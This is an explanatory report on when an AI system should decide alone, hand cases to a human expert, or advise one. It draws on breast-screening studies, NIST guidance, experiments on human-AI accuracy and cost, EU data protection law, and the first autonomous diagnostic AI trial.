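# Human proficiency and domain expertise when AI decides alone, defers to an expert or advises one

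## The three uses of AI in a decision and the people each one needs

Many organisations now use AI systems in decisions about individual cases: whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, whether a statement circulating online is false. The AI can play one of three parts. In autonomous use, its output is the decision and no person reviews the case first. In deferred use, the AI decides some cases and hands the others to a human expert. In advisory use, a person decides every case and sees the AI's output as an additional opinion. ("Defer" here always refers to the AI handing over a case, never to a person giving way to the AI.)

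The configuration sets who decides and what the person and the AI each see of the other's judgement. It matters for staffing because the same radiologist or caseworker needs different abilities under each configuration.

### One screening programme, three configurations

Researchers have tried AI in nearly every role in breast screening, so it is a good first case. In Germany's national programme, two radiologists independently read four X-ray images of each woman. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women who went through this process at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In this study, called PRAIM, radiologists could choose for each examination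 whether to use an AI system from the German company Vara.

That was advisory use. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the worklist, but radiologists still read them. For the most suspicious examinations, it showed nothing until the radiologist had finished reading. If the radiologist then judged the images unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspect region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. The alert appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the alerts, and the 1,077 they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. In this kind of use, radiologists still do all of their old job and must also weigh a second opinion against a view they have already formed.

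Eisemann and colleagues also modelled deferred use, in which the AI alone decides the examinations it tags "normal" and radiologists decide the rest. The software had tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, so radiologists would have read fewer than half. In the model, cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15% lower. However, 20 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group despite a "normal" tag would have been missed.

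The mix of images the radiologist reads would also change. About 6 in 1,000 women in the study had cancer, but by the study's counts the rate was about 14 in 1,000 among examinations without the tag. A radiologist who read only those would see fewer images, with cancer more than twice as common among them, and would no longer see many of the ordinary ones. The radiologist would also never see the examinations that the AI had wrongly cleared.

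In autonomous use, no radiologist reads the mammograms. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies, four of which included an AI reading alone. They left those results out of their pooled analysis because the arrangement had no direct counterpart in clinical practice. People are still needed to set the score at which the AI recalls a woman, check how its decisions turn out and switch it off if necessary. Someone skilled in reading mammograms also has to recognise from samples when the AI has begun to miss tumours. Otherwise a missed tumour is found only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

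### The NIST passage and its status

The three-way division comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January 2023, NIST released the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide to managing the risks of AI in any sector. A companion Playbook suggests actions for each item in the framework, including MAP 3.4, which concerns the proficiency of people who operate AI systems or work with them. *Map*, the Playbook chapter that contains this item, describes arrangements ranging from fully autonomous to fully manual and names three: AI systems can make decisions autonomously, defer them to a human expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion.

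According to NIST, people who use an AI system to make decisions, often about other people, have rarely helped to design or build it. NIST's example is health care, where physicians know medicine but not data science or engineering and, depending on the application, probably don't need that technical knowledge. NIST concludes that the challenge is "leveraging, and not replacing, practitioner domain expertise" rather than educating users about what the AI can do. That conclusion is open to dispute, since the same item recommends training materials and certification procedures. NIST gives no figures for "rarely", and its *Appendix A* lists domain experts among the people who design AI systems. The claim is therefore best read as applying to the many people who later use a product, not the few its makers consulted.

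The framework is voluntary, and NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the Playbook's suggestions as suit them. Version 1.0 is under revision and the Playbook will follow, according to NIST's notices, which give no date. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a note now at the head of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). In February 2026 several industry groups urged the Commerce Department, to which NIST belongs, to keep the framework's core structure while it prepared what their letter called "targeted modifications", according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). NIST's topic page for the field, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework after an edit on 30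 September 2026.

The deletions would not change the substance of MAP 3.4. But MAP 3.4 relies on GOVERN 3.2 to define who does what in a human-AI configuration, and NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) places GOVERN 3.2 under a heading about workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, which is very unlikely to stay as it is. An organisation that cites these items by number should keep a dated copy.

### Roles, and three kinds of knowledge

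Four roles recur across the three uses. A practitioner is a professional with expertise in the decision's field, such as a physician, who usually had no part in building the AI. An operator is anyone who runs the system once it is in use, whether or not they are an expert in the field. A developer builds, trains and tests the model. An overseer is responsible for whether the whole arrangement works and has the authority to change or stop it. NIST advises organisations to distinguish overseers from the people who use the system, and assigns governance to management, senior leadership and the board.

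One person can be both practitioner and operator, as when a radiologist reads images with the AI viewer open. In autonomous use, the operator is often not a practitioner. A technician may run the system all day without being able to read a mammogram, but still has to notice when work falls outside the operating boundary, meaning the cases, inputs and conditions for which someone has shown that the AI works and has authorised its use.

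Job descriptions tend to conflate domain expertise, general AI literacy and proficiency. Domain expertise is knowledge and skill in the field itself, such as a radiologist's ability to read scans without AI. General AI literacy is knowledge that applies to many systems, such as knowing that a model can do worse on a population unlike the one in its training data. Proficiency is the narrowest of the three, a demonstrated ability to do one's part of the work with a given AI system in a given setting.

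The setting belongs in that definition because the same AI can leave people with identical training doing rather different jobs in different places. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second human reader with a Google AI system in a test on past cases from two London screening centres. One centre sends a case to arbitration, where further readers settle it, only when the first two disagree about recall, while the other arbitrates every recall. With the same AI, arbitrations rose by 142% at the first centre and by 22% at the second.

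### Measuring whether the AI is right

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the AI (or a person) gets right. It misleads when the condition is rare. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a program that calls everyone healthy is 99.4% accurate and useless. Two other measures separate the kinds of error:

- Sensitivity = cancers flagged ÷ all cancers
- Specificity = healthy women cleared ÷ all healthy women

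A useless program that labels every case negative has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. Most AI systems produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a case counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared the same version of Google's system with the first human reader on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with the reader's 43.7%. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with the reader's 95.2%, which means the AI raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

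Those sensitivities are less alarming than they look, and a buyer can learn little from them without knowing which cancers were counted. The researchers followed the women for 39 months. Warren and colleagues used the same length of follow-up and also counted cancers found between screenings or at the next one, many of which no reader could have seen at the time. In their test, the pathway with AI caught 92.3% of the cancers that screening had originally found, 8.8% of those that appeared between screenings, and 49.2% of the total.

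A system's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% probability turn out true. Calibration is separate from the ability to tell cases apart. In the example above, a program that gave every woman a 0.6% chance of cancer would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless. A system can also rank cases well even if its scores can't be read as probabilities. Transpara, another mammography product, gives risk scores from 1 to 10, and a 10 places an examination in the highest risk group without implying that cancer is certain. The distinction matters most to people who must act on the number itself or who set the cut-off at which the AI hands a case over.

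### Leaning too hard on the AI, or too little

Automation bias is accepting an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. For example, a radiologist who sees the tag "normal" might only glance at the images and miss a visible tumour. In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group, and 25 among 107,164 in the control group, where nobody saw the tag. Automation bias would produce a lower detection rate in the AI group, but so might chance, given so few cancers, or the fact that radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI.

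Under-reliance, the opposite fault, is giving the AI's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. Warren and colleagues found 93 women with cancer whom the AI had correctly flagged for recall but whom pairs of human readers then decided not to recall. Some of that was probably under-reliance. But the researchers knew the tumour's location for 84 of the women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had failed to mark it correctly. A reader who checks the place the AI marked and sees healthy tissue has a decent reason not to recall the woman. In another 24 cases the AI had marked the right place and nothing else, and the readers' decisions there are harder to excuse.

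Arbitration also raised specificity in the AI pathway from 88.2% to 96.8%, which works out to roughly 3,900 women spared a needless recall. A reader who always deferred to the AI would have caught the 93 cancers where it was overruled, but would also have recalled far too many women without cancer. Cases where the AI was right are therefore not enough to show that readers relied on it too little.

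### Levels of automation, and what three categories leave out

Engineers had a more detailed scale long before NIST's three categories. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about remotely controlled undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that decides, acts and ignores the human. Levels in between include a computer that suggests one option, one that acts if the human approves, and one that acts unless the human vetoes it in time. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added in 2000 that a system can operate at different levels when gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. NIST's categories distinguish who decides but omit most of this detail. They are easier to use, but they fit badly when one system combines more than one use.

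Screening systems often mix the three uses. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which began reporting in 2023, low- and intermediate-risk examinations went to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, based on the AI's score, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026). The software also marked suspicious areas, though Sossavi and colleagues report that it did so only on examinations scoring 8 or more out of 10. The use was advisory because a person read every examination, but the AI's score also determined how many people read each one.

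In another arrangement, the AI's reading counts alongside a human's. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) evaluated a workflow in which the case closes if the AI and the first reader agree, and goes to a second human if they do not. The AI neither decides alone nor advises anyone. Published labels are little help in classifying such systems. For example, Eisemann and colleagues describe PRAIM's design as "decision referral", although radiologists read every examination.

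The AI does not read every case. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that in the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, the system did not read 1,260 examinations, about one in ten of those it might have read, because they met its exclusion criteria. A software fault had already kept the images of 4,992 other women from reaching it. Someone had to read those mammograms without AI. A programme therefore needs staff with the abilities required for each route a case can take, including the one without AI.

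## How to choose between the three uses

To choose, an organisation needs past cases with known answers. On those cases it should measure how often its experts are right without the AI, how often the AI is right alone, and how often the experts are right when they see the AI's output in the arrangement the organisation plans to use. It should also measure how often the experts and the AI are wrong on the same cases, because the averages don't show this.

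Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases an expert gets 20 wrong and the AI gets 15 wrong. If the AI's 15 errors are all among the expert's 20, the expert is never right where the AI is wrong, and even a perfect referee choosing between their answers would get only 85 right. If the errors overlap as often as chance predicts, both are wrong in 3 cases and the referee could get 97 right. Neither the expert's accuracy nor the AI's changes between the two scenarios, so a buyer who has only the vendor's accuracy figure and an audit of the staff can't tell whether the expert and the AI are worth combining.

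The referee's score is the most that a combination could achieve. Real people usually fall well short of it.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, screened 5,126 papers for experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many tested several conditions, which gave 370 effect sizes. They measured effect size with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

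On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If the law or an organisation's own rules exclude automation, the relevant comparison is between advised and unaided experts, and on this evidence advice usually helps. If the organisation could let the AI decide, advised experts need to be compared with the better of the expert and the AI alone, and on average the combination did worse.

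The average conceals a split. When people alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI produced a gain over the people (g = 0.46). When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination was worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One research group whose work is in the data ran the same design on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
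|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to believe the AI. They did not test that explanation, but it fits the two rows. In the bird task, people knew enough to accept the AI's answer mostly when it was right.

The meta-analysis is mainly evidence about advisory use, since people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) had an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, too wide to show whether dividing the work helps or hurts. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and the participants included students and online workers as well as doctors, so the overall average can't predict how one hospital's radiologists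 will do with one product. It is more useful to look separately at tasks where people do better alone and tasks where AI does. This distinction has probably become more important, because AI has improved a great deal since mid-2023 and now outperforms people on more tasks. Designers also can't count on explanations or displays of the AI's confidence to improve results, since neither made a significant difference on average.

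### Why a good adviser can make a person worse

It is odd that people do worse than an AI whose answer they can see, since they could copy it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In its mathematical model, a person and an AI each have pieces of evidence about a case, some of which they share. A person who reasons ideally knows which pieces are shared and counts each one once. That person never does worse than the AI alone, and does better whenever they have evidence that the AI lacks.

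People often treat two opinions as independent even though both rest partly on the same evidence, which economists call correlation neglect. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two flags raise it to 83.1% if they come from separate evidence. But if the physician and the AI are both reacting to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the probability stays at 6.5% after the second flag, and a physician who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation will believe it is 83%.

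The general result needs a few symbols. Let *p* stand for the precision of what everyone knows before looking at the case, *h* for the precision of the person's evidence and *a* for that of the AI's evidence. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so more precise evidence leaves less uncertainty.) Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The average squared error is then:

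- Person alone: 1 / (*p* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1 / (*p* + *a*)
- Person who sees the AI's output and ignores the overlap: 1 / *T* + 2λ*a* / *T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*

The first term in the last line is the error that the person would make if the evidence really were separate. The second is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears when λ is zero. Setting *p* and *h* to 1, as Amin and colleagues do in their charts, gives the following ranges for *a*, the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's:

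| Share of the AI's evidence that the person already has | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | up to 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

In each row the AI should eventually decide alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Training, or a display that separates new evidence from shared evidence, would help people use AI better and so raise the threshold at which automation becomes the best choice. In the model, the AI's precision also can't exceed that of all the evidence available to it, so where much of the decisive evidence never gets to a computer, the AI may never reach the threshold.

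The paper is theoretical and leaves the measurement of overlap to later work, but it suggests looking at how much evidence the expert and the AI share. A radiologist and an AI that read the same mammogram probably share most of their evidence. A caseworker who has interviewed a claimant knows things that an AI reading only the file does not, so the case for combining their judgments is stronger.

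### Finding the cases to automate

An organisation can make different choices for different cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) develops a way to divide the cases that requires no theory of how people reason. It applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a statement is true.

The AI gives a calibrated probability *x* that the statement is true. V(*x*) is the share of cases that people get right when they see that probability. If the AI decides instead, it answers "true" when *x* is above one half and "false" when it is below, and it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*. The best available accuracy at each level of confidence is therefore:

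W(*x*) = max{V(*x*), *x*, 1 − *x*}

A person should decide when V(*x*) is the largest of the three, and the AI should decide otherwise. For example, if the AI's figure is 90% and people who see it are right only 80% of the time, involving them means 10 fewer correct answers in every 100. An ideal reasoner who saw the figure would be right at least that often, so in this method, as in the model of Amin and colleagues, automation helps only because people use the AI's output imperfectly.

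To estimate V, the researchers ran an online experiment with 1,501 American adults in July 2024. Each participant judged 30 statements from an existing database built from Wikipedia, saw the AI's probability and a link to a Google search, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, without internet access. The researchers had recalibrated its probabilities against the true answers.

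When the AI was completely uncertain, V(0.5) was 0.62 with people deciding, well above the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. When the AI was confident, people did worse than the AI's prediction shown on their screens. The crossing points were 0.33 and 0.69, so the AI should decide cases below 0.33 or above 0.69, and people should decide those in between.

Using V, the researchers could predict the accuracy of untried arrangements. In September 2024 they tested five of these on new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under every arrangement.

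| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the second test |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, unaided people decide the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | no people to test |
| People decide every case and see one of three signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
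| Unaided people decide every case | 67.3% | 68.9% |

(The 73.5% is the accuracy that participants achieved in the first experiment, which used that arrangement.)

The predictions were good, with a largest error of 1.6 percentage points and the main comparisons in the right order. Deferred use was 2.6 points more accurate than giving advice on every case. Within deferred use, showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The small gain makes sense, since a probability near 50% gives a person very little information. If an organisation can't automate, advice is still worth having, because it raised accuracy by 3.5 points over unaided judgement. A signal with three levels worked as well as an exact probability.

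People who saw the AI's probability for every statement spent an average of 44.6 seconds on each. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and left the rest to people, the average across all statements fell to about 20 seconds, and accuracy was higher. Compared with letting the AI decide everything, this arrangement got about 16 more statements right per 1,000 and took roughly 21 minutes of human work for each additional correct one. Whether the improvement justifies that time depends on the statement.

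### Effort, confidence and a newer model

People also put in less effort when the AI was sure, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% probability than when it gave 50%. That is sensible if the AI is right, but it means people scrutinize the AI's confident errors least. In this experiment the loss was modest and appeared mainly on statements that the AI rated as probably false.

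Most of the shortfall arose instead because participants put too much faith in what they had found out for themselves. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would add 0.1. In an earlier experiment by Agarwal and other colleagues, radiologists gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate themselves. An organisation should therefore measure V with its own staff. A curve from online volunteers may have the wrong shape for professionals, and it does not show which fault their training should correct.

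V also allows a forecast for a better AI, because only the distribution of *x* has to change. The researchers did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, with web search:

| | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best mixture of the two | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people in the best mixture | 45.5% | 13.9% |

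(These are estimates on a random sample of 5,000 statements, so the figures for GPT-4o differ slightly from those above.)

With the newer model, people would check 139 of every 1,000 statements, and about 4 more would be judged correctly than if the AI decided alone. If people decided every statement, 34 fewer would be judged correctly. In two years, the best arrangement for this task went from dividing the work between people and AI to nearly autonomous AI, so an organisation that had fixed its arrangement in 2024 would now be losing accuracy. The AI's true error rate is probably lower than the table implies. When the researchers checked 20 cases in which Sol disagreed with the database, the database was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

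Nobody has yet run the experiment with people and Sol together. The forecast assumes that people would respond to a probability from Sol the way the 2024 participants responded to the same probability from GPT-4o.

### What the method takes for granted

The method rests on the assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys, not on its wording or how the AI arrived at the number. This can fail when the person and the AI share evidence. Suppose a person knows exactly what the AI knows. If the AI is at 50% because the evidence is balanced, that person can only guess. But if the message says 50% because it groups cases the AI is sure are true with cases it is sure are false, the same person will get every case right.

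Amin and colleagues object that this kind of dependence matters most in human-AI work. It was weak in the fact-checking data, where the correlation between human and AI assessments was 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. Unaided people still did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for them. The assessments of two people reading the same mammogram are likely to be far more correlated. For mammograms, the method is still a good way to generate a proposal, but the second test becomes essential.

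A bigger limitation is that the participants had no training in fact-checking. Unaided, they scored only a few points above the 65.4% they would have got by calling every statement true. Professionals might be worth consulting on many more cases. The participants also learned the right answer after each statement, which a caseworker or radiologist rarely does.

Information passed only from the AI to the person. A system could instead collect the person's judgement first and use a formula to combine it with the AI's. The researchers estimated that an ideal formula would reach 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for the best arrangement they tested, so one-way communication lost little here. The gap could be wider in a field where experts know more.

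An organisation that already shows staff a probability on every case can apply the method to its own records, as long as it later learns the right answers. It groups the cases by the AI's probability, compares staff accuracy with the AI's in each group, and tries the resulting division of cases on new ones before adopting it. The trial matters because people change their behaviour when the mix of cases changes. Learned deferral rules, which a computer derives from past human and AI decisions, usually treat human accuracy as fixed, so they can go wrong.

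### What the last few errors cost

The comparison so far has ignored the cost of accuracy. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) ask how a firm can reach a required accuracy at the lowest cost. They start from the premise that AI performance improves predictably with more data and computing power, but with diminishing returns. A firm may therefore get good accuracy cheaply but have to pay many times as much for near-perfect accuracy.

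If reading images fills 60% of the working time in a job, an AI that takes over 80% of the reading cuts labour by 48%, and one that takes over all of it cuts labour by 60%. Going from 80% to all of the reading saves another 12% of the original wage bill but requires the most expensive improvement in the AI. Many firms would do better to stop short of full automation and let people handle the rest, with the AI either sorting normal from abnormal cases or narrowing the options for a human reader.

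Li and colleagues applied this reasoning to 420 vision tasks in the US economy. They estimate that a firm building its own system would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply when many firms share one system and its development cost.

This result differs from that of Amin and colleagues, who find that automation is best in the end, because the two groups minimise different things. Li and colleagues hold accuracy at the level the task requires and minimise cost, and they count no benefit from an AI being more accurate than people. Amin and colleagues minimise error and ignore cost. A buyer has to consider both error and cost. For someone who rents a general-purpose model by the query, as a fact-checking service might, the development cost is already spread over millions of users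 and the main expense is human time. That favours more automation than the 11% suggests.

### The cost of errors, and whether anyone can undo them

The thresholds of 0.33 and 0.69 apply when wrongly answering "true" is as bad as wrongly answering "false". They would be clearly wrong for breast screening, because the AI would clear women with nearly a one-in-three chance of cancer.

If a false alarm does harm *F* and a missed case does harm *M*, the AI should treat a case as positive whenever its probability exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a programme regards one missed tumour as being as bad as 50 needless recalls, that threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The comparison with people must then use the total harm from their errors at each level of confidence, instead of V. The method allows this, but the overseer and the profession, not the vendor, must decide whether a missed tumour is as bad as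 20, 50 or 200 needless recalls, because that is a value judgement.

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) proposes assigning the AI's role by the risk and complexity of the task. It reserves autonomous use mainly for simple, routine work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. A label of high or low risk isn't enough to judge reversibility. A platform can reinstate a suspended driver within a day, but the driver has still lost a day's income. Someone also has to notice an error before it can be corrected. A claimant whose benefit an AI refuses knows about the refusal and can contest it, but a woman whose mammogram an AI wrongly clears has no reason to complain, so a right of appeal doesn't help her. Tasks where errors can go unnoticed like this need either a human reader or regular checks on the cases the AI has closed.

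Afroogh and colleagues also report advice from Dai and Singh, who studied AI in healthcare in 2023. The AI should act as a gatekeeper for patients at low risk of disease, and give a second opinion after the specialist for those at high risk. For some patients in the middle, where uncertainty is greatest, clinicians did better without it. Afroogh and colleagues extend this last point to tasks of intermediate risk in general, but the extension is weakly supported. A patient's risk here is the probability of disease, whereas a task's risk is the harm a mistake would cause, and how uncertain a case is doesn't determine how much harm a mistake would do.

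### Time and the supply of experts

The time available sometimes determines the choice. An emergency braking system in a car has to act before the driver could review its output, so advisory use would defeat its purpose. A benefits office that takes weeks over a claim can't use time pressure to justify leaving people out of the decision.

The supply of expert hours limits how many cases the AI can hand over. At the pace of the fact-checking experiment, a service with 10,000 statements a day would need about 56 hours of human work daily if the AI handed over 45.5% of them, and about 17 hours at 13.9%. If it has staff for only 10 hours, it can't use the theoretically best mixture. It should then give people the cases where they improve most on the AI. In the experiment, those were the cases near 50%, where people gained 12 points. People gained almost nothing on cases close to the thresholds,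 so those could go back to the AI.

A shortage of experts can also make an AI advisory in name only. If a caseworker has one minute for a file that takes ten to read, the AI is in effect making the decision, even if the caseworker is officially responsible for it. Courts and regulators have also begun to look at how such arrangements work in practice.

### Legal limits on automated decisions

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a social benefit or automatically rejecting an online credit application. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), an organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them,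 or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive categories, and all these rules apply regardless of how accurate the AI is.

Adding a person doesn't automatically take a decision outside Article 22. Europe's data protection authorities have said since 2017 that the person's involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. An AI that an organisation regards as advisory can therefore be making the decision in law. The best defence is evidence that staff have the time, information and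 authority to reach a different answer from the AI's, and that they sometimes do.

Deferred use raises its own legal problem because no person reviews the cases the AI decides alone. If a screening programme let an AI clear mammograms alone, and a court ruled that clearing a woman significantly affects her, the programme would need her explicit consent or a basis in substantial public interest, because the images are health data. A lawyer should assess the automated part of the caseload separately.

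Choosing the wrong use can be expensive. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over the automated deactivation of drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The fine is the second-largest yet under the GDPR. Uber's systems had suspended drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares. CNIL's *Automated decisions*, a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, attributes the finding against Uber to the complete absence of human intervention. Uber plans to appeal. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, and denied the regulator's claim that computers had permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. It also said that in 2021 it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for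 low ratings.

The European Commission proposed loosening this rule's test of when automation is "necessary" for a contract, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could then justify automation simply by designing its service around it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis of a leaked Council draft, found that member states appeared to have dropped the change. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and a summary of it by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), mentions no change to Article 22. The final law could still differ, so anyone planning autonomous use in the EU should check the final text.

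Rules differ outside the European Union. Since February 2026, the United Kingdom has permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they involve sensitive data. California's rules on automated decisions take effect in January 2027. A multinational may have to configure the same AI differently in the United Kingdom and the European Union.

### Keeping a human decision-maker when the AI is more accurate

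Even when the law allows automation and the AI makes fewer mistakes than the experts, there is still a case for leaving the decision to a person. Average accuracy can conceal a few disastrous errors, and Afroogh and colleagues argue that a human may catch these even when the AI performs better overall. A flaw in one AI system also affects every similar case, whereas a hundred caseworkers make different mistakes. Many people affected by a decision also want it made by a human who can hear them out and answer for the result. In the Uber case, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair similarly said that a computer should not make decisions with such consequences on its own.

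Human decision-makers also make errors that harm the people affected. In the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, putting people in charge of every case meant 34 more wrong answers per 1,000. Protection against rare disasters could justify those extra errors only if people really provide it, and there is reason to doubt that they do. The fact-checkers spent the least time on the cases where the AI was most confident, which is where a rare and serious error would be hardest to see. Afroogh and colleagues cite evidence that faulty AI misleads clinicians at every level of expertise, including specialists. They present this as a reason to keep humans involved, but it is at least as strong a reason not to rely on humans as a safeguard.

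The wish for human contact is easier to satisfy, because it doesn't always require a human decision. A nurse can explain an AI's result, and an official with the power to overturn a refusal can hear the claimant's objections. Some people will still want a person to make the original decision. That preference is legitimate, and an organisation may honour it if it tells them how much accuracy they are giving up.

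The choice depends largely on what evidence the expert has. An expert who examines the patient or interviews the claimant may have evidence that would expose the AI's worst mistakes, so removing that person because the AI is slightly more accurate on average would be reckless. But an expert who looks at the same image as a more accurate AI, for less time, is a poor safeguard. The organisation would probably prevent more harm by having that expert handle appeals and check a sample of the AI's decisions.

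## When the AI decides alone

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports that it has detected more than mild disease, that it has not, or that the images aren't good enough. No eye specialist looks at the photographs. The FDA based its decision partly on a trial that is still a good model for how to set up an automated system.

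### The trial behind the first system

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 US primary care practices between January and July 2017. IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial, so an outside contractor locked the software before the first patient arrived and held the images and results until the end. This kept the company from adjusting the threshold once data came in.

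Certified photographers also took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, along with OCT scans, which show retinal swelling in cross-section. Specialist readers graded these without seeing the AI's output. The AI flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the thresholds of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance after discussions with the FDA.

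The pass mark was less strict than it looks, because the formal test required strong evidence only that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. Before a trial, an organisation that writes its own acceptance test should set both the result it wants and the minimum it must show the system exceeds. The gap between these two figures largely determines how many patients the trial needs.

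An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to a stricter comparison, less experienced photographers, and a less selected group of patients. A buyer who has only a laboratory figure can expect a similar drop.

### Four hours of training

Existing staff at the practices ran the system, and they had to attest that they had never photographed eyes before. They had one four-hour session on taking the images, improving them when the software rejected them and submitting them, with no further training during the study.

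Each patient needed four photographs, and the software checked the image quality within seconds. After three failed attempts, the operator dilated the patient's pupils with drops and tried up to three more times. This process produced a result for 96.1% of patients. About 65% needed no retry, and 24% needed the drops.

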